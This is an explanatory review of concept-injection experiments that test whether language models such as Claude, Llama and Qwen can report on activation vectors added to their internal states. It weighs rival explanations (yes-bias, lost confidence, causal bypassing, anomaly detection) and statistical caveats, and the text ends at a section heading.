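# Concept Injection and Introspection in Language Models: Critiques, Rival Explanations and Replications

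## What concept injection is and what it is meant to show

Concept injection is a method for testing whether a large language model can report on its own internal state. A researcher takes a pattern of numbers that represents a concept, such as bread, adds it to the model's internal activity while the model processes text, and then asks the model whether it notices anything. Because the researcher knows which concept was added, they can check the model's reply. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced the first results in October 2025. In the full account, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey (2026) concludes that some Claude models have a limited and unreliable form of introspective awareness. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download, and several of them interpret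 the results differently.

Conversation alone cannot show whether a language model can introspect. Models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, so a model can fluently describe its inner life whether or not the description matches anything inside it.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer computes an update, partly from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds it to the token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. "Activations" can mean any of the numbers a model computes on the way to its output, but in these experiments the word nearly always means the residual stream at one layer.

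After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by dividing e^(z_i), where z_i is the logit of token *i*, by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens *j*. The software then chooses the most probable token at temperature 0, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities at temperature 1. It adds the token to the text and runs the whole computation again, so from the second generated token onwards the model's input includes its own earlier output. The model could therefore infer what has happened to it from the text it has just written.

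Much of the dispute concerns two scores, those of "yes" and "no". The difference logit(yes) − logit(no) equals the natural logarithm of p(yes)/p(no), and it is negative when "no" is more probable. It can change considerably while the model's answers stay the same. Vogel (2025), in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, injected the concept "cat" into a model from Alibaba's open Qwen family and measured the next-token probabilities after "The answer is". The probability of "yes" rose from 0.150% to 0.522%, but "no" stayed above 99%, so counting answers would not reveal the change. The logit difference rose from about −6.5 to about −5.3, so the odds of "yes" grew roughly three and a half times.

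### Making a concept vector and adding it

To get a vector for bread, Lindsey gives the model the request "Tell me about bread." and records the activations at the last token before the reply begins. He does the same for 100 other words, among them desks, gondolas and laughter, and subtracts their average:

v(bread) = a(bread) − mean of a(w) over the 100 baseline words

The subtraction removes what all the requests have in common, such as the chat format and the fact that somebody wants information. What remains should be mostly about bread. The injection itself is one addition, made at a chosen layer:

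h′ = h + α·v

Here h is the activation the model would have had without the injection, v is the concept vector and α is the injection strength. As an example with invented numbers, imagine a residual stream with only three values. The activation for bread is (5, 1, 2) and the average over the other words is (4, 1, 0), so v = (1, 0, 2). Later, on unrelated text, the activation at the same layer is h = (2, 3, −1). With α = 2, the new activation is (2 + 2, 3 + 0, −1 + 4) = (4, 3, 3). Every later layer then computes from (4, 3, 3), just as it would if the model had produced those values without the injection.

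Researchers build concept vectors in different ways. For some examples, Lindsey subtracts the model's activations on ordinary text from its activations on the same kind of text in capitals to get an "all caps" vector. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) average activations over all the tokens of the prompt, then rescale the vector to length 1 before multiplying it by α. A strength of 2 is therefore a different amount of interference in each paper, and strengths can't be compared directly across papers. It is also uncertain whether a vector represents the concept it is labelled with. Lindsey acknowledges this limitation and tries many concepts to address it.

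### The trial

Lindsey's standard prompt opens with a message from someone who claims to study the inner workings of language models. This person says they can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind, and will inject a thought about a specific word on 50% of trials and leave the other 50% as controls. The experimenter then supplies the model's reply, "Ok." In the final message, the person announces Trial 1 and asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"

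Injection starts at the line break just before "Trial 1" and continues through every token of the model's reply. The vector is therefore still acting while the model answers, which is one of the things critics object to. Some later experiments stop the injection before the reply begins.

A control trial uses the same text but no vector. If a model answers "yes" on injection trials and "no" on control trials, the prompt's wording cannot explain the difference. The critics Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the design tests for privileged access, meaning information about the model's state that its input does not contain. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) define the detection rate as P(detect | injection) and the false positive rate as P(detect | no injection). They also measure P(detect and identify | injection), which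 requires the model to name the right concept as well. They credit a model with introspective awareness only if its detection rate exceeds its false positive rate, since a model that always said "yes" would have a perfect detection rate.

In a successful trial with the vector for "constellations", Claude Opus 4.1 began its reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought!" and went on to name constellations, mentioning Orion and the Big Dipper. In a trial with the vector for "ocean", which Lindsey counts as a failure, it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector had plainly affected this reply, even though the reply reported no injected thought. Even at the best settings, Opus 4.1 succeeded only about 20% of the time.

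Lindsey claims support for only two parts of a successful reply, the "yes" that reports detecting a thought and the name of the concept, and allows that the rest, such as how vivid the thought seemed, may be embellishment. The "yes" is the stronger evidence, because adding a concept vector makes a model talk about the concept anyway. A correct name may therefore come from what *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) calls causal bypassing, where the intervention produces an accurate report without any awareness of the state. Macar and colleagues likewise find it unsurprising that a model with an added "bread" direction outputs the word "bread".

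### Four criteria for introspective awareness

Lindsey sets four conditions that a model's description of its internal state has to meet.

**Accuracy** requires the model's description of itself to be true. A model fails this criterion if it claims to know something it doesn't know or gives a false account of how it did a calculation.

**Grounding** requires the description to depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model can correctly call itself a transformer-based language model without inspecting anything, because it learned that phrase in training.

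**Internality.** The influence must not pass through text the model has already written. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes an earlier demonstration in which a version of Claude under a similar intervention talked about the Golden Gate Bridge incessantly, but showed no sign of recognising the obsession until it had mentioned the bridge repeatedly. In one of Lindsey's trials, the model denied any injection, wrote "My current mental state feels like my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself. Any reader of that sentence could have drawn the same conclusion, so Lindsey's scoring requires the model to report the thought before or as it names the concept.

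**Metacognitive representation.** The report must come from an internal representation about the state, such as "a thought about love", and not directly from the state itself. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating the neurons that make it say "love". The model begins its answer with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it add "love". The sentence is accurate and grounded, but the model had not internally recognized the thought before finishing the sentence.

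Lindsey acknowledges that he does not demonstrate the fourth condition directly, and he calls this an important limitation. He argues for it indirectly. A vector for bread can make the model say "bread", but it has no obvious connection with the word "yes". He therefore argues that if the vector leads the model to answer "yes", the model must have registered in some form that the thought was there. He adds that it may have registered only that something was unusual given the context.

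Singh and colleagues think that behaviour of this kind cannot establish the fourth condition. They describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of an activation passes a threshold. Such a rule could catch injections reliably, and its reports would be accurate, grounded and internal, but nothing in it would be about the state as a state. They compare an ordinary computer program, which uses the values in its memory, with a reflective program, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Accuracy scores do not show which of the two a language model resembles. They argue that finding out requires tests on which the two accounts predict different behaviour and, ultimately, evidence about how the model works inside.

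### Other ways to get a "yes"

The indirect argument also depends on there being no simpler route from an injection to the answer "yes". Critics have proposed several.

One possible explanation is a yes-bias, meaning the injection might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To check for this, researchers can inject the same vector and ask a control question that is unrelated to injections and whose answer is "no". Lindsey wrote 20 of these, half about the world ("Do snakes have eyelids?") and half about the model ("Are you a human?").

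Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, and Sridharan, in *Introspection or entropy*, suggest that injection makes the model less confident in general. An unaltered model is very sure that the answer is "no", so its logit difference starts far below zero. Almost any disturbance that scrambles the computation will bring the difference closer to zero and occasionally flip the answer. On control questions with the answer "no", this loss of confidence looks just like a yes-bias. A question such as "Is the Earth round?" distinguishes the two, because a yes-bias should make the model surer of "yes" and lost confidence should make it less sure.

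A reader commenting on Morris and Plunkett's essay suggested another explanation. A model mildly steered towards "ocean" may write about a walk on the beach that leads up to the word, rather than simply repeating it. Claiming to detect an injected thought would be an excellent way to lead up to it. If so, detection rates should fall when the prompt offers another way to mention the concept or penalises mentioning a concept.

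The remaining rival explanation is anomaly detection, in which the model senses only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues point out that in a design with only injected and normal trials, the trials with altered activations are exactly the trials with an unusual state, so a model that senses only the unusualness would score as well as one that senses the intervention. Separating these two abilities requires a third kind of trial, with strange text and unaltered activations. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, derive a further prediction. If a model senses that something is unusual but not what it is, its wrong guesses should be words it tends to produce by default, unrelated to the injected concept.

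| Explanation | What the injection does | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-bias | Raises the score of "yes" for any question | Control questions shift towards "yes" as much as the detection question does |
| Urge to mention the concept | Makes the model seek an opening for the concept word | Detection falls when the prompt gives another opening or penalises the mention |
| Lost confidence | Shrinks the gap between "yes" and "no" | Firm "no" answers shift towards "yes", and firm "yes" answers towards "no" |
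| Anomaly detection | Makes the model's state unusual | Odd prompts also lead to reports of an injection; wrong guesses are default words |
| Real self-monitoring | Creates a state that the model represents as its own | Only the detection question shifts; odd prompts without an injection lead to no such report |

Some tests distinguish between fewer of these explanations than they seem to. If the model is asked the reversed question "Was this a control trial?" during an injection, self-monitoring predicts a shift towards "no". Lost confidence predicts the same shift if the model would normally have said "yes", so the result means little without comparing it to the shift on an unrelated question whose answer is also "yes". More than one explanation can also be true. An injection might push every answer towards "yes" but push the answer to the detection question further, in which case only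 the excess needs a further explanation.

Researchers disagree about whether anomaly detection is a rival explanation to introspection. Lindsey offers it as a possible mechanism behind his results, in which the model checks whether its activations differ from what the context would lead one to expect. Lederman and Mahowald are willing to count detecting an anomaly without knowing its content as introspection. They compare it to an influential account of human introspection on which people sense that something has happened in their minds and make up the details afterwards. Singh and colleagues reserve the word for a capacity that represents the model's own states. Researchers could therefore agree on an experiment's results and still disagree about whether the model introspected.

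## The original Claude results: how large the effect is and how the settings were chosen

All of these interpretations start from the success rate of about 20% that Lindsey found for Claude Opus 4.1 at the best settings. How much this result can support depends on what he counted as a success and how he chose those settings.

### The sweep and the judge

Lindsey chose 50 words at random, including dust, sadness and dirigibles, and made a concept vector for each. He varied the injection layer, at roughly even intervals from the bottom of the model to the top, and set the injection strength to 1, 2, 4 or 8. For every combination of model, layer and strength he ran 50 trials, drawing the concepts at random and generating 100-token replies at temperature 1. He always injected a vector at the layer he had taken it from, so the sweep doesn't show whether a layer does well because the model represents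 concepts clearly there or because later layers can use an injection there well.

Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. To succeed, a reply had to:

- say that the model notices an injected thought;
- name the right concept;
- report the thought before naming the concept, or in the same breath (the internality criterion);
- be coherent.

Lindsey's grading instructions are strict in some places and loose in others. A reply fails if its first word is the concept or if the model claims to detect the thing itself (real dust, say) rather than a thought about it. If the model denies having mental states, the reply counts as incoherent. But the judge can accept a closely related concept, and one of the sample passing answers Lindsey provides is "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" followed by the word. A model that had only become more likely to talk about the concept could write that sentence.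 If many successes took this form, the 20% figure would overstate how often the model reported noticing anything.

The 20% figure may also understate detection, because a reply that correctly reports an injection but names apples when the concept was bread counts as a failure. A success therefore requires both detection and identification, while a false positive only requires the model to claim that it detects a thought. Lindsey calculates a net score by subtracting the false positive rate from the success rate, which holds injection trials to a stricter standard than control trials. The net score is thus a cautious measure of whether models can do the whole task, but a poor measure of whether they can tell the two kinds of trial apart.

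Opus 4.1 did best with injection at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. When Lindsey injected concepts at later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting a thought, or reported the thought only after mentioning the concept.

### Ten successes in fifty trials

About 20% of 50 trials is about 10 successes, which is not many. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a margin of error on a proportion, runs from

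[p + z²/2n − z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

to the same expression with a plus sign before the square root. With p = 0.2, n = 50 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it gives 0.221 ± 0.109, or about 11% to 33%. The true success rate at this setting could be one in nine or one in three.

Comparisons between models are even less certain. A model with 5 successes in 50 has an interval of about 4% to 21%, which overlaps with Opus 4.1's even though its success rate is half as high. These intervals also account only for chance variation among concepts like the 50 on the list. When Lindsey tested separate lists of people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs, Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", so a different list would have given a different headline figure.

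Lindsey observed 0 false positives over 100 control trials for the released Claude models, which he calls production models. The true rate could still be as high as about 3.6%, the 95% upper limit. Lederman and Mahowald later also found no false positives in a total of 80 control trials on two open models.

### Taking the best of many settings

Lindsey reports the result at the layer and strength that worked best, which he chose after seeing the results. This tends to inflate the reported rate. With 50 trials per layer, some layers will score above their true rate by luck, and the best-scoring layer is likely to be one of them.

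Suppose that a model's true success rate is 10% at each of ten layers (an illustrative number), with 50 trials per layer and independent results across layers. Each layer yields 5 successes on average, but one might yield 7 and another 3. The best of the ten averages about 8.5 successes (17%), and its most likely result is 8 (16%). A layer chosen in advance would reach 10 successes only about 2.5% of the time, but the best of ten would do so about 22% of the time. A true rate of 10% at every layer could therefore quite easily produce a headline result of 20%.

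The calculation overstates the problem if most settings work so poorly that they have little chance of scoring best by luck. Strength 1 is often too weak for the model to notice and strength 8 often makes it incoherent, so fewer combinations have a realistic chance of scoring best.

Picking the best setting can turn a rate of 10% into 17%, but it can't produce the whole effect. Suppose injection did nothing and the model said "yes" 3.6% of the time at every setting, the highest rate the control trials allow. The chance of 10 or more "yes" answers in 50 trials (20%) at a given setting would then be about 1 in 100,000. Even if Lindsey had searched ten layers at four strengths, the chance of getting such a result at any setting would be at most about 1 in 2,400. A lucky success would be rarer still because the model must also name the right concept.

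So the injection causes the successes, but it might do so by biasing the model toward "yes" rather than through anything like noticing. Such a bias would also leave the uninjected controls unaffected. Lindsey found no rise in "yes" answers on his control questions, a result other researchers have since examined closely.

The usual remedy for selection is to fix the settings and collect new data, and Lindsey did some of this. He kept the layer and strength he had already chosen when he tested the lists of people, countries and so on, and success was above zero in every category. With a reworded version of the main prompt, Opus 4.1 succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. If he used the same layer and strength there too, those trials are a fresh sample, and they suggest that selection had not inflated the original figure by much.

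Lindsey's other experiments give mixed evidence on whether this layer is special. In one, he injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to say what word it was thinking of or to copy the sentence. Opus 4.1 did best when he injected at the same layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. In another, he inserted a word into the model's response and asked afterwards whether it had meant to say it. Injecting the concept of that word beforehand made the model more likely to claim the word as its own, but only around a layer slightly past the middle, not at the two-thirds layer. Lindsey infers that different forms of introspection use different mechanisms. That may be right, but choosing the best layer separately for each task also gives each task another chance to succeed.

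He varied the prompts much less, using one or a few templates per experiment, and he warns that results may depend significantly on the wording. In the sentence-reading experiment, he noticed informally that the Opus models performed substantially worse without the words "Answer immediately".

### How the other trials fail

Most trials at the best setting fail, and they fail in several ways. Sometimes the model says that it detects nothing. This is typical at low strengths, where Lindsey allows that the injection may be too weak to notice. But the model also misses some concepts at strengths that are sufficient for others, which looks more like a real gap in whatever ability it has.

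In other trials the model denies any injection but mentions the concept in its denial, as in the "ocean" reply. Lindsey allows that the model may have had some awareness of the injection, masked by another tendency such as an impulse to refuse. The reply also shows that a tendency to mention the concept does not always lead to a "yes", which bears on the idea that models say "yes" so that they can mention it.

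At high strengths, the concept dominates the model's answer. Under the "vegetables" vector the model said that "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and under "dust" it described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. Strong enough injections produce garbled text. Successful reports therefore come from a fairly narrow range, in which the vector is strong enough to affect the answer but weak enough that the model can still give one. The right strength differs from concept to concept, so a single strength for all 50 words will be too low for some and too high for others. Tuning the strength for each word might raise the success rate, but it would involve even more selection.

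### Weaker models, helpful-only models and base models

Lindsey tested nine production models, from Claude Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, as well as some base models and unreleased "helpful-only" variants. Base models have had no post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The helpful-only variants start from the same base models as the production versions, but their post-training aims to minimise refusals and puts less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty.

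| Models | Injection trials, best setting | Control trials |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | About 20% success | No false positives |
| Other production models | Lower success rates | Essentially no false positives |
| Helpful-only variants | Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 clearly exceed their false positive rates | Many false positives in some variants |
| Base models | No success beyond the false positive rate | Fairly high false positive rate |

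The two most capable models performed best, and Lindsey takes this as a sign that introspection may improve as models do. The evidence for a trend is thin, because he found no strong relation between capability and performance among the remaining models, and the models differ in many other ways that he could not control for. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) reports the same 20% for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with only eight billion parameters.

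Selection also affects this comparison, because each model is reported at its own best setting. A model with a true success rate of 2% at each of ten layers would show a best rate of about 5% on average. The weaker models' low but visible scores may therefore mean very little.

The helpful-only variants show that performance depends heavily on how readily a model says "yes". Some older production models are reluctant to take part in introspective exercises at all, and their helpful-only versions do better. But willingness also produces false reports. When the helpful-only Opus 4 claimed to detect a thought that nobody had injected, it most often named an apple or an elephant. A production model that almost always denies having unusual thoughts will have a low false positive rate, but it will also miss most injections. The gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate is therefore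 the informative measure, and it is significant for three of the helpful-only variants even though they say "yes" more readily.

Lindsey concludes from the base models that post-training is key to eliciting strong introspective awareness. But the net score is the rate of correctly named concepts on injection trials minus the rate of false alarms on control trials, so a model can detect injections and still score below zero. Suppose a base model claimed to notice an injected thought on 30% of control trials and 50% of injection trials, but named the right concept on only 10% of injection trials. Its net score would be 10% − 30% = −20%, even though it was telling the two kinds of trial apart. The base models' scores show that they don't name the right concept more often than they raise false alarms, but they may still be able to detect an injection.

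### The transcripts that Lindsey chose

The 20% figure excludes the best-known replies. For his first examples, such as "all caps", "shutdown" and "appreciation", Lindsey built each vector from a pair of texts and chose the texts and injection strengths by hand. He calls the examples "intentionally cherry-picked", but says that they weren't especially difficult to find and that he didn't pick among replies, since he generated them at temperature 0. Opus 4.1 also does better on abstract concepts, especially emotional ones, and these examples tend to be of that kind.

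The transcripts from the 50-word list are less clear-cut. With the "secrecy" vector, the model suggested "concealment, hiddenness, or privacy" but wrote that it could not tell an injection from its own reflection on the task. With "poetry", it asked whether the mere possibility of an injection might have made it more sensitive. In both cases the model named roughly the right concept but hedged on the most important claim, that the concept had been injected. The judge had to grade such replies YES or NO, so some of the 20% will depend on how it treated hedges.

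### Asking without mentioning injection

Lindsey tested a prompt that does not explain the set-up by asking Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", while injecting concept vectors at the best layer and strength 2. The model answered yes in 42% of 50 trials with injection, compared with 20% without it. Only 2 of the 50 replies suggested introspective awareness. In one, with the vector for "amphitheaters" injected, the model described architectural spaces in its processing, like concert halls or amphitheatres. In the other, with "memories" injected, it reported parallel threads of recall.

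Lindsey takes this to suggest that the explanation improves the model's ability to detect injections, and that some of the ability remains without it. The 2 replies only weakly support the second claim. The model had no reason to present the concept as foreign, and a tendency to write about amphitheatres would produce much the same paragraph.

The rise in affirmative answers is also compatible with a mild bias towards "yes" that would be hidden on questions the model firmly answers "no". The model says "yes" on 20% of trials with nothing injected, so a "yes" means little here, and a general push towards "yes" would be easy to see on this kind of question. Going from 20% to 42% roughly triples the odds of a "yes". The same push on a question the model answers "yes" 1% of the time would raise the rate to just under 3%, a change that 50 trials would probably not reveal.

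Given two other short prompts, "What are you thinking about?" and "What's going on in your mind?", Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept clearly more often than the other models did. Lindsey considers these successes less impressive, because the model only has to talk about whatever the vector steers it toward.

### Later Claude models

Lindsey ran his experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full test on a newer Claude model. Outside researchers can't run one, because the method needs access to a model's activations and Anthropic does not release its models' weights. The replications that Singh and colleagues list used open Qwen models.

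Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study that mostly uses Sonnet 4.5. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought, and started its reply for it with a claim to have detected one. With nothing injected, the most likely next word was "elephant", one of the two most common answers from the helpful-only Opus 4. They then injected a concept during the user's message only, so the vector was not applied to the model's reply. The model reported the injected concept in most trials. With the "lightning" vector, it did not produce the word until the point in the reply where it had to name the thought.

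Their main vectors differ from Lindsey's. For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated the change in activations that, on average over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word later. They also took vectors made with Lindsey's method and split each into a part that can be built from these word vectors and a remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but injecting it alone led the model to name the concept almost as often as injecting the word vectors did. Injecting the remainder rarely had this effect, even at several times the strength.

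This is some evidence about how a Claude model finds the name of an injected concept. It doesn't show whether newer models detect injections more often than Opus 4.1 did, because a model can't say "no" when its reply already contains the claim that it detected one.

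## Whether the injected vector simply produces the answer

When Opus 4.1 names the ocean while a vector for "ocean" is active, the simplest explanation is that the vector put the word there. A model scores each possible next token by comparing its final vector h with a list of weights w for that token. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the token's logit is w·h, the sum of the products of matching numbers. An injection near the last layer changes this to

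w·(h + α·v) = w·h + α(w·v)

Suppose that w·v is 1.5 for "ocean" and 0 for "bread", and that the strength α is 2 (invented numbers). The logit of "ocean" rises by 3, which multiplies its odds against "bread" by e³, or about 20. An injection at an earlier layer passes through more computation, but it also tends to make the model write about the concept. The model can do this without representing anything about itself.

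Concept words also appear when nobody asks about injected thoughts. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated yes-or-no questions under injection, and it mentioned the injected concept more often as he raised the injection strength. Lederman and Mahowald found that a large Qwen model named the concept much less often when they switched off a mid-to-late-layer injection before the reply, but still detected injections about as often.

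### Causal bypassing

Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett named the general problem in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (November 2025). A report is grounded, in their sense, if it depends causally on the state it describes. The usual test is to change the state and see whether the report changes too. This assumes that the intervention changes the report by changing the state. But the intervention might change the state and separately cause a matching report. The report would then be accurate on every trial, even though changing the state alone would not affect it.

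Morris and Plunkett give three examples:

- Researchers train a model to take risks, and the training also teaches it the fact "I am risk-seeking". If the model somehow stopped taking risks, it would still describe itself this way.
- A prompt contains a hint. The model uses the hint in its reasoning and also mentions it in its answer, but it would have mentioned the hint whether or not it had used it.
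- A researcher injects a vector for "bread", and the vector directly causes the model to talk about bread.

They compare the first kind of case to a person who has read that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. That person can correctly say that they are doing this without noticing themselves do it. The difference matters because training can't supply a memorised fact for every situation, so a report that depends on the state itself is more likely to stay accurate in unfamiliar circumstances.

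The bread example fits this account less neatly than the other two. Training can change a model's behaviour and its stored beliefs separately, but injecting a concept vector changes the model's internal state, and any difference in what the model then says follows from that change. If "bread" describes the altered activations, the report is grounded in them, but if it describes a thought that the model recognises as its own, the vector could produce the word without that recognition. Lindsey treats this kind of case, in his example of a model stimulated to say "love", as a failure of metacognitive representation rather than of grounding, but on either classification the model's naming of the concept proves little by itself.

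To avoid bypassing, Morris and Plunkett recommend changing an internal state with an intervention that could not plausibly produce an accurate report except through that state. A perfectly precise intervention would rule out other routes to the report, but with less precise ones, researchers have to judge which other routes are plausible.

Researchers can get closer to this standard when the state is a single number. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report, among other things, how active one of their own neurons was at a particular token. After ordinary training, the reports closely matched the neuron's activity on new text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running, the reports matched the new values no better than chance for neurons in late layers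 at tokens before the last. The models had apparently learned to estimate the neuron's activity from other signals that normally vary with it. Adding overwritten values to the training made the reports match the neuron's actual values much more closely.

These models' failure shows that a report can look very accurate on ordinary text without depending on the state it describes. It doesn't show that Claude's reports have the same flaw, because these models learned a narrow task. Concept injection has the opposite weakness, since it tests only altered states. Tang and colleagues require success on both natural and altered values, and classify a model that succeeds only on altered ones as detecting anomalies.

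### Why the "yes" is harder to explain

Morris and Plunkett originally thought Lindsey's experiment was the only one they knew of that effectively ruled out causal bypassing, though just for the model's claim to have detected an injection. They saw no way for an "all caps" vector to make a model report an injection except through the state it altered. Lindsey uses the model's "yes" mainly to argue for metacognitive representation, but Morris and Plunkett think he overlooks its more basic value as evidence of grounding.

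The way Lindsey makes his vectors also counts against a direct push towards "yes". Suppose that the activation for each word *w* is the sum of a part c that all the "Tell me about" requests share and a part d(w) specific to the word. Subtracting the average gives

v(w) = [c + d(w)] − [c + mean of d] = d(w) − mean of d

The shared part cancels, along with any push towards "yes" that it contained. A direct push could remain only in the word-specific parts, and there is no obvious reason why those parts would all push towards "yes" for words as different as dust, poetry and milk.

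Lindsey also injected the vectors in reverse. If v raised the score of "yes" the way it raises the score of "ocean", then −v should lower it, because α(w·v) changes sign. At strength 4, the reversed vectors were about as effective as the originals at making the model report an injected thought. The thoughts it claimed to notice had no visible pattern and included "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". So the "yes" probably doesn't come from a simple addition to its score. Something in the later layers seems to respond to the disturbance whichever way the vector points. This could be a mechanism that monitors the model's state or a loss of confidence in the default answer "no".

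Detection depends only partly on the size of the disturbance. The model detected no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

Another way to avoid a bias towards "yes" is to use a task that doesn't ask a yes-or-no question. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed models ten labelled tokens and injected a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the altered token or answer "none", and only the first token of its reply counted. A vector for "ocean" is not obviously connected to the label "6", and a general push towards agreement would not favour the correct label over the other nine.

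| Model | Correct position, with injection | Correct "none", without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These figures are averages over six ways of labelling the tokens. Guessing among the ten positions would give 10% accuracy, and random vectors of the same length gave less than that. The rates would probably be lower for concepts in general, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in preliminary trials.

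Zou and colleagues also looked at the model's attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. One group of heads affected whether the model reported any position, and another helped select the position. Resetting the first group to its normal output suppressed reports even when the second group still carried the location. They argue that the model therefore doesn't translate the injected change directly into an answer. Their results make it hard to claim that a vector can produce reports only by promoting the words in them. But a model could find the altered token by responding to whatever stands out, so the task doesn't show that the model represents the change as a change in its own thoughts.

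### Detection has to come before the concept word

In the original experiment, Lindsey's rule about the order of the reply excludes cases where the model infers the injection from its own text, as in the "amphitheaters" trial. But the vector is already active while the model reads the final question, so it can affect the answer before the model writes anything. Lindsey rightly argues that detection this early must come from an internal mechanism. A bias towards "yes" would also be internal and act just as early, though, so the order of the words doesn't show which of the two produced the "yes".

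### Unrelated questions whose answer is "no"

Lindsey tested for such a bias with 20 control questions, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", and Opus 4.1 did not answer "yes" more often under injection. At high strengths its replies became incoherent and were neither affirmative nor negative, but this did not happen at strength 2, which he used in the main experiment.

The result rules out any effect strong enough to overturn a firm "no" on every subject. It also makes it unlikely that the model was too confused at strength 2 to answer yes-or-no questions.

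However, the detection question differs from the control questions in subject and also in being the only one that comes with a story about injected thoughts. In that setting, an injection might make the model more willing to accept strange claims about itself without affecting its knowledge of biology. Lederman and Mahowald found some evidence of this in a large Qwen model, which kept answering "no" to plain questions but often wrongly said "yes" to questions that more closely resembled the detection prompt.

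### "Yes" as a pretext

The control questions also can't rule out that a model says "yes" because this lets it mention the injected concept next. In the comments on Morris and Plunkett's post, a reader described a playwright who will win $1,000 for working the word "aardvark" naturally into a play about the neuroscientist Penfield. In one scene, Penfield stimulates a subject's brain and asks whether they feel anything. The playwright has the subject say "yes" and describe an aardvark, without seeing one or much caring what the subject is supposed to be experiencing.

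If an injected vector works like the bet, the model says "yes" only so that it can mention the concept. This would explain how the vector could lead to a "yes", which Morris and Plunkett had been unable to see. In a note crediting "Derek", they added to their post that even the detection question might not avoid causal bypassing. The hypothesis also predicts Lindsey's control results, since saying that snakes have eyelids would not help a model bring up the ocean.

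Lindsey tested this idea with a control experiment inspired by Derek Shiller, which changed the end of the prompt. The new prompt asked the model to say what the thought was about if it detected one, and otherwise to "tell me about a concept of your choice". A model injected with the concept of the ocean could now mention the ocean whichever answer it gave. Opus 4.1 consistently answers "no" without an injection, so if the injection only made it more likely to mention the ocean, it should usually have said "no" and then chosen the ocean as its concept, and detection should have fallen sharply. The model detected the injected concept in 9 of 50 trials (18%), compared with about 10 in the original experiment.

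This is good evidence that the pretext doesn't explain most of the effect. It could still explain part of it, because with 9 successes in 50 the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 31%, so the true rate might be only half the original 20%. Lindsey doesn't report how often the model said "no" and then chose the injected concept, which would have shown how strongly the injection pushed it to name that concept. The new prompt also doesn't rule out the other explanations, since a general push towards "yes", or a sense that something is unusual, would produce detections with either wording.

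Another comment on the post proposed a stronger test, in which the experimenter says that some trials contain thoughts about X, injects a different concept, and asks whether the model detects a thought. Saying "yes" would lead the conversation towards X and away from the injected concept, so a model that says "yes" only as a pretext for talking about the injected concept should lean towards "no". Sridharan ran a version of this test on open models in *Introspection or entropy*. The shift towards "yes" was about the same whether or not the question named the injected concept. This is evidence against the pretext hypothesis in those models, but also against the idea that they detect the specific concept.

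### What an unchanged "no" can hide

Lindsey's control counted answers, which can miss a shift in the logits that is too small to change the answer. Most of his control questions are easy, so even before injection, the model is probably much more likely to answer "no" when asked whether humans can breathe underwater than when asked whether a thought has been injected.

Suppose that logit(yes) − logit(no) starts at −5 for the detection question and −10 for the factual question, and that an injection adds 3.6 to both. These numbers are invented, but they fit what Lindsey observed:

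| Question | Chance of "yes" before | Chance of "yes" after |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (−5 to −1.4) | 0.7% | 20% |
| Easy factual question (−10 to −6.4) | 0.005% | 0.2% |

The injection pushes the model equally hard towards "yes" on both questions, yet the model appears to detect a fifth of the injections and to have no bias towards "yes". The expected effect on the factual question is only one extra "yes" in about 600 answers.

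The control is somewhat better at revealing lost confidence. If the injection shrank both gaps in the same proportion, the gap on the factual question would go from −10 to −2.8, and the model would answer "yes" about 6% of the time. But a uniform push would still not show in the answers, so finding it requires measuring the logits.

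## Llama 8B: a general push towards yes, and tasks that escape it

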